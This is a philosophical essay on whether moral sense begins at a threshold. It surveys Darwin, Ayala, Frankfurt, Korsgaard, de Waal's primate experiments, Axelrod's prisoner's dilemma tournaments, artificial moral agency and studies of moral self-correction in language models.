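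Darwin's account of conscience is a threshold view, although he thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind". He defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think that any of the lower animals could do this. By this definition, a Newfoundland dog that drags a child out of the water is not acting morally. On his account, the ingredients of conscience increase gradually, but conscience itself is absent until they have developed far enough.

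Intellect doesn't determine what a conscience demands. Darwin wrote that if people lived exactly as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

A weakness in this theory is that a lasting desire isn't always a better one. Envy can last for decades, and Darwin admitted that the wish for another man's property may be as persistent as any desire. If a man forgives an enemy in a moment of pity and then regrets it for years, the theory seems to imply that he is bound by conscience to take revenge. Darwin could reply that other people's approval matters too. But some communities approve of revenge, and he himself told of a man in Western Australia who grew thin and restless because he hadn't yet killed a woman of a distant tribe to avenge his wife's death from disease. The theory explains well why a creature with a good memory feels regret, but it is less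 successful at explaining the thought that one ought to have acted differently.

### Ayala's three abilities

The evolutionary biologist Ayala (2010) argued in *The Difference of Being Human* that moral judgement requires the ability to foresee the consequences of an action, judge some outcomes as better than others, and choose between courses of action. Pulling a trigger is open to moral judgement only if the person foresees that the bullet will kill, regards the death as better or worse than the alternative, and could have chosen not to pull it.

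Ayala thinks all three come from high intelligence, which natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors make and use tools. A toolmaker has to see a stone as a means to something that doesn't exist yet. Moral judgement then arose as a by-product, much as feathers first kept animals warm and later let birds fly. He describes an "evolutionary threshold" and compares it to water, which heats up gradually but begins to turn to steam at 100°C. He doesn't say which measure of intelligence corresponds to temperature. He suggests our ancestors may have crossed the threshold when creative language appeared, but accepts that we may never know.

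A chess program has at least a limited form of all three abilities. It works out what will follow from each move, scores the resulting positions and picks one move out of perhaps thirty, but it has no view about right and wrong. Ayala would say that the program doesn't really judge or choose, because it lacks free will and can't form abstract concepts. That may be true, but then the threshold depends on free will and abstract concepts, not on the three abilities alone.

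The program also has no concern for its opponent. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking account "in a sympathetic way" of how one's actions affect others, yet his three conditions don't include sympathy, which is where Darwin's argument began. If an octopus, a mostly solitary animal, became as intelligent as a person, it would have a moral sense on Ayala's account, because it could foresee, evaluate and choose. It might have none on Darwin's, because it would have no social instincts to compare, in memory, with its other desires.

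Ayala also denies that other animals have even the beginnings of a moral sense. He argues that natural selection could not have built one gradually, because passing judgement has little effect on survival unless it changes behaviour. But judging others usually does change behaviour. An ape that thinks badly of a cheat may stop sharing food with him, so even crude judgement could be useful. Ayala allows that moral judgement could have become an advantage later, by encouraging cooperation within groups.

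### Wanting to have different wants

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to override the craving. The other takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called people like the second man "wantons", and thought that very young children and all non-human animals were wantons too.

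Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if he doesn't care which of his wants move him to act. A wanton can be very clever about getting what he wants, so intelligence alone doesn't make someone a person in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt was asking what makes someone a person with free will, rather than what a moral sense is, and he said that wants about wants needn't be moral. For example, someone may wish that ambition moved him more strongly. Such wants may be necessary for judging one's own motives, but having them isn't the same as judging those motives right or wrong.

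A short program can have a simple version of this structure. A robot might have two goals, charging its battery and cleaning the floor, and a rule that lowers the priority of charging whenever charging has taken precedence three times in a row. It would then have a setting that governs its other settings, as Ashby's homeostat did, but nobody would say that it is ashamed of charging too often. A moral sense would begin in very small programs if it required only one process that regulates another, and Frankfurt's two-level account doesn't specify what else it might require.

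The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010) that biologists have neglected "normative self-government", the capacity to be motivated to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. Suppose two people each find a purse and return it. One likes the owner and enjoys pleasing her, while the other would rather keep the money but thinks she ought to give it back. On Korsgaard's account, only the second certainly acts from a moral motive. Mihailov explains that she is criticizing evolutionary theories that identify morality by its results, such as sharing, helping and making up after fights.

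Korsgaard's *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* adds that rationality, for Kant, is the ability to consider whether one's reasons are good, which is "not the same thing as intelligence". A chimpanzee could therefore keep getting better at finding fruit without getting any closer to morality. The boundary is still sharp, but it depends on how creatures relate to their own motives, not on how complex they are. Korsgaard here resembles the defenders of the organisational view, though she has a very different kind of organisation in mind.

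She credits Darwin with at least trying to explain how self-government evolved, but finds his explanation unsatisfactory. Drawing on Nietzsche and Freud, she speculates that it began when instincts of dominance turned inwards, so that an animal that had once submitted to a stronger one began to command itself. The suggestion is interesting but would be hard to test.

### Acting well without reflecting

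People often do good without reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) notes that we praise people who jump into a river to save a stranger without stopping to think. It also reports the objection that Korsgaard's standard excludes young children and perhaps many adults. Korsgaard could answer that her standard requires only the capacity to reflect, and the rescuer could have asked herself whether she ought to jump. This answer covers most adults but not three-year-olds.

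Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who argues that animals can act for moral reasons, raises a more basic problem with the idea that reflection gives people control over their motives. A thought about a motive is just another mental state, so we can ask what controls that thought. Similarly, if a second thermostat controls the first, we can still ask what controls the second. Frankfurt's theory has the same problem, since a person who has wants about his wants might also have wants about those.

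Rowlands proposes a category, the moral subject, for creatures that sometimes act for moral reasons but aren't responsible for what they do. In an experiment by Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015), rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to do this faster, and when rats could choose between freeing the companion and getting food, they tended to free the companion first. If a rat helped because its companion's distress made it feel distress too, Rowlands would say that the rat responded to something that really was bad, even though it couldn't form the thought that it was bad.

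A baby monitor that plays a lullaby whenever it hears crying also reliably responds to distress by reducing it. If tracking something bad and acting against it were enough to have a moral reason, the monitor would have one for playing the lullaby. Rowlands can exclude the monitor because his account relies on emotions, and it has none. But his boundary then depends on whether a system can feel, which we can't determine from its complexity or usefulness.

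### What monkeys and apes do

The primatologist Frans de Waal makes the most extensive case for continuity. In *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2005), he attacks what he calls veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin layer of culture over a selfish animal nature. He accepts that chimpanzees may not be moral beings, but argues that morality grew out of capacities they share with us, mainly empathy and reciprocity.

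Frans de Waal and his colleagues recorded how often chimpanzees groomed each other in the morning, then gave the group bundles of leaves around noon and watched nearly 7,000 interactions over the food. A chimpanzee was more likely to share with one that had groomed it earlier. It did not share more with the others, as it would have if being groomed had simply put it in a good mood. Up to two hours had passed since the grooming, so the chimpanzees apparently remembered who had groomed them.

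Another study looked at how chimpanzees behave after fights. Those not involved often go to the loser and put an arm around it. They made contact with victims more often than with aggressors, and more often after serious attacks than after mild ones, as one would expect if they were responding to distress. De Waal and Filippo Aureli used the same method on macaques and found no consolation. De Waal suggested that consolation might require distinguishing clearly between oneself and others, an ability he linked to recognising oneself in a mirror.

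Researchers have since reported consolation in some monkeys, rooks, ravens, dogs and horses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These reports weaken the case for a threshold between monkeys and apes, because a boundary based on not having seen a behaviour can be revised whenever someone observes it. They don't show that all of these animals understand the feelings of the animal they console.

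De Waal's most famous evidence is about fairness. He and Sarah Brosnan taught capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for food. The monkeys usually accepted a slice of cucumber, but if they saw a partner get a grape for the same token, they often refused to trade or threw the cucumber away. They refused even more often if the partner got the grape without giving up a token.

A monkey may refuse cucumber simply because it can see a grape. To test this, Brosnan and de Waal put grapes in view without giving them to another monkey. Refusals fell over the course of testing, whereas they rose when a partner received the grapes. But Ayala cites work by Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2009) in which capuchins rejected food whenever something better was visible, whoever got it. Other researchers think the animals are disappointed with the experimenter, who could have given them something better and didn't.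 If so, they have expectations about how others should treat them, but they aren't comparing their rewards with anyone else's.

Even on de Waal's reading, the monkeys object only when they get the worse reward. A monkey with a full sense of fairness would also share her grapes with a partner who got a worse reward, and de Waal's monkeys didn't. Following the philosopher Edward Westermarck, de Waal holds that an emotion is moral only if it is disinterested, meaning that it concerns how anyone should be treated. He thinks humans go "radically further" than other primates in this respect, so he and Korsgaard disagree less than their reputations suggest.

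### Where Korsgaard and de Waal disagree

*Primates and Philosophers* contains a version of de Waal's lectures with responses by Korsgaard and others. Korsgaard wrote that the essence of morality is "the ability to form and act on judgments of what we ought to do". An animal may lack this ability and still be kind because it cares about another. She also rejected veneer theory, since she thinks that self-government is part of human action at every level, not a layer on top of it.

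De Waal replied by dividing morality into three levels. He put sentiments such as empathy at the lowest, the social pressure that makes members of a group behave in the middle, and judgement and reasoning at the top. He found strong parallels to the lowest level in other primates, weaker ones to the middle level, and hardly any to the top. Korsgaard can accept almost all of this, but they disagree about whether the lower levels are part of morality or only material from which it developed.

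Later, de Waal (2013) tried to narrow the gap by defining normativity as adherence to an ideal or standard. He argued that primates correct departures from a harmonious state when they make up after conflicts, protest against unequal shares and break up fights between others. Breaking up fights is the best of these examples, because the peacemaker isn't a party to the quarrel. But the definition is too broad for de Waal's purpose, because a thermostat also corrects departures from a standard. Peacemaking also doesn't show whether the animal could ask itself if harmony is worth preserving, which is Korsgaard's question.

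An experimenter could look for cases in which an animal enforces a rule despite its own interest, its friendships and its fear of punishment. If a chimpanzee took food from its closest ally and returned it to an unrelated low-ranking victim when nobody else could see, affection and fear would be poor explanations, and the act would be evidence of disinterested judgement. It still wouldn't show that the chimpanzee could question the rule.

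### A short program that cooperates

Reciprocity can occur without judgement. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

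The shortest program in the first tournament was Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, at four lines. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It came first out of fifteen programs, including one that moved at random. The longest entry had 77 lines and finished second from last. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received more than sixty, and Tit for Tat won again.

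A game of five rounds shows how it works.

| Player | Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Tit for Tat | Constant defector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Constant defector | Tit for Tat | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Constant defector | Constant defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Tit for Tat never scores more than its opponent in a game, but it does well in a tournament because two Tit for Tat players score 15 points each, while two defectors score only 5 each. If players meet at random, and a share q of them play Tit for Tat while the rest defect, Tit for Tat averages 15q + 4(1 − q) points per game and a defector averages 9q + 5(1 − q). Tit for Tat does better when q is more than one seventh. This threshold is in the share of players who cooperate, and the same four-line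 program runs above and below it.

Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. Against Tit for Tat, a program that cooperated for four rounds and defected in the fifth would earn 17 points. Axelrod prevented this in his second tournament by making the length of each game random.

These results show that an observer can't infer a moral sense, or even much intelligence, from two creatures returning each other's favours. Some reef fish let cleaner fish eat the parasites on their skin, and chase or otherwise punish those that bite the mucus instead. De Waal recognised this problem, so he studied the memory and motives behind food-sharing in chimpanzees as well as the sharing itself.

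The tournaments don't show that moral judgment is an extension of simpler conduct. If one copy of Tit for Tat defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, and the two alternate defections for the rest of the game. An accident in the first of five rounds lowers their combined score from 30 points to 25. A person could ask whether the other player meant to defect, but Tit for Tat can't represent the difference between an accident and a betrayal. It also doesn't respond to how players treat anyone else.

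A slightly longer program does respond to how a player treats third parties. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated players with a public score, which rose when they helped someone and fell when they refused. Other players helped only those with a high enough score, and cooperation could evolve. Such a player refuses to help a stranger because of what he did to a third party, which looks much like the disinterested disapproval that de Waal did not find in his monkeys. This favours the continuity view, as far as behaviour is concerned. Korsgaard would reply that the program refuses without thinking it ought to. Since a very simple program can behave impartially, the threshold theorist has to draw the boundary by what produces the behaviour.

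### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. They required an agent to be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. They counted such an agent as a moral agent if it could do moral good or harm.

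Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer considers. In Floridi and Sanders's example, the matchbox machine counts as adaptable for an observer who sees only its games, but not for one who also sees the beads and the fixed rule for them. Their account therefore resembles the observer-relative view.

Floridi and Sanders imagined a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature. If it could revise its own criteria, it would be an agent, and a morally good one as long as it kept the patients' well-being within agreed limits. A program of a few lines can revise its own settings, so moral agency in this sense can begin at a very low level of complexity.

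Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. A system is accountable for harm if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has the right intentions and understanding. They compared artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although they think they are playing a game. People don't hold the dogs responsible, but the dogs are still the source of the good. When an artificial agent does harm, people can modify it, disconnect it or delete it.

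Critics dispute almost every part of this. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers have no intentions of their own, and that their behaviour always reflects the intentions of the people who design and use them. Kenneth Himma held in 2009 that moral agency requires consciousness, since it makes no sense to praise or blame something that experiences nothing. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf argued in 2008 that a machine may seem to its users to change unpredictably, but its designers see the program that produces the changes and remain responsible for it.

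The last objection is compatible with the theory, since a thermostat can be the source of harm while its designer is responsible for it. The first two are partly disputes about the term "moral agent", since Floridi and Sanders don't require a moral agent to be responsible for what it does. But calling the thermostat "accountable" is misleading, because people who are accountable can usually explain themselves. The theory mainly helps us decide where to intervene after something goes wrong. It concerns how people judge a system's effects and doesn't settle whether the system can judge anything.

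### Asking language models to be fair

Language models can write fluent moral judgements, and one experiment seemed to find the model size at which such an ability begins. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. One test described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The description doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The researchers asked such questions with and without an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The instruction began to reduce biased answers at about 22 billion parameters, and it worked better in larger models and in those with more training on human feedback.

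In 2024, Guangliang Liu and colleagues lowered this threshold in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, reporting that a model with 3.8 billion parameters corrected itself very well after suitable safety training. The original figure of 22 billion therefore applied to one family of models and one way of training them. Before calling the change sudden, researchers would also have to rule out that the scoring method made gradual improvement look that way.

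Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the larger models were better at following instructions and had learned more about concepts such as stereotyping. Another of their tests asked models to fill in a pronoun for someone with a certain job. By changing the instruction, the researchers could get the large models to follow either of two ideas of fairness, using neutral pronouns or matching the actual proportions of men and women in the job. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the largest model favoured white applicants over black ones by 3 per cent. When the researchers told it not to discriminate and had it reason step by step, it favoured black applicants by 7 per cent instead of treating the two groups equally.

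Liu and colleagues also gave their models unethical instructions, and models of all sizes did badly at resisting them. A person with a moral sense can tell that "avoid stereotypes" is a better instruction than "use stereotypes". If a system obeys both equally well, it has shown that it understands both standards, but not that it uses either one to judge right from wrong.

Results from 2025 suggest that moral self-correction is shallow in other ways. In *Discourse Heuristics for Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu and colleagues found that it relies on shortcuts in the wording of the training examples. Models could often detect an immoral answer, but had trouble identifying what made it immoral when they corrected it. Training that improved one of these skills didn't reliably improve the other.

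*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared several leading models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say no when a user asks whether to report a colleague and no again when she asks whether to keep quiet, and those answers can't both follow from one standard. The researchers traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so a larger model wouldn't necessarily be free of them.

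*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A dilemma and its standard answer may appear many times in a model's training data, so a good answer to it is weak evidence of competence.

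Nearly all existing tests measure performance, meaning whether a model's output agrees with a standard the testers chose. To get closer to measuring judgement, a tester could write an unfamiliar case, then change one morally relevant detail and several irrelevant ones. A competent judge would change its verdict only for the relevant detail, and would keep that verdict when a user pressed for the opposite. A model that passed still wouldn't satisfy Korsgaard, who would want to know whether the verdict could move the model to act, but it would have done better than current tests require and better than many people.

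### Whether agency is enough to make a moral patient

Babies show that a being can be a moral patient without much agency. It is harder to tell whether a being can have a lot of agency without being a moral patient. Imagine a robot that spends thirty years building an observatory on an empty planet. It plans, repairs its mistakes and sometimes reconsiders its priorities, but it has no experiences. If an astronaut smashes it for fun, has she wronged it?

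One argument for yes is that people can be badly off without feeling it. If a woman's husband deceives her for years and she never finds out, many would say that her life went worse than she thought, because she wanted an honest marriage and didn't have one. The robot likewise wanted the observatory and now won't have it. Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that agency of this kind may be enough for moral standing even without feeling. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treated robust agency and consciousness as separate possible routes to moral patienthood in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024).

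A Kantian might argue that anyone who pursues goals and expects others to respect them can't consistently ignore the goals of another agent. Korsgaard's *Précis of Fellow Creatures* summarises her Kantian account of what we owe to other animals, which doesn't require them to be capable of morality. In her view, they matter because things can be good or bad for them and they experience them as such. That supports the moral standing of a dog, which pursues its own good and feels how it is going. It gives less support to the standing of a robot that pursues goals but feels nothing.

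Peter Singer, who argues that animal suffering matters as much as similar human suffering, holds that a being has no interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view, the astronaut has destroyed something valuable but wronged nobody, unless other people cared about the observatory. Singer's defenders can also point out that the deceived wife is conscious. Her case may show that what is good for a person depends on more than her feelings, but it doesn't show that anything can be good for a thing without feelings. To learn whether the robot had feelings, we would need evidence of experience. A marker such as unlimited associative learning is meant to provide that evidence, rather than evidence of agency.

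If every goal counted morally, we would owe something even to very simple systems. Opening a window would frustrate a thermostat's goal, and a course of antibiotics kills enormous numbers of bacteria, which have goals on the organisational view. Some environmental ethicists accept that every living thing has a good that deserves respect, but give a bacterium's good very little weight. Even small weights add up, though, and goals can be easy to satisfy. An engineer could claim to have done more good than a hospital by building a billion devices whose only goal was to stay switched on and leaving them running.

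A defender of agency could avoid this by counting only agents that reflect on their goals, which would include the robot but exclude the thermostat and the bacteria. But it isn't obvious why reflection should matter so much. Perhaps a creature that reflects can mind when its plans fail, but minding sounds like an experience, and the robot has no experiences. If minding only means having a want about another want, a short program can have that too, and the engineer could add one to each of the billion devices.
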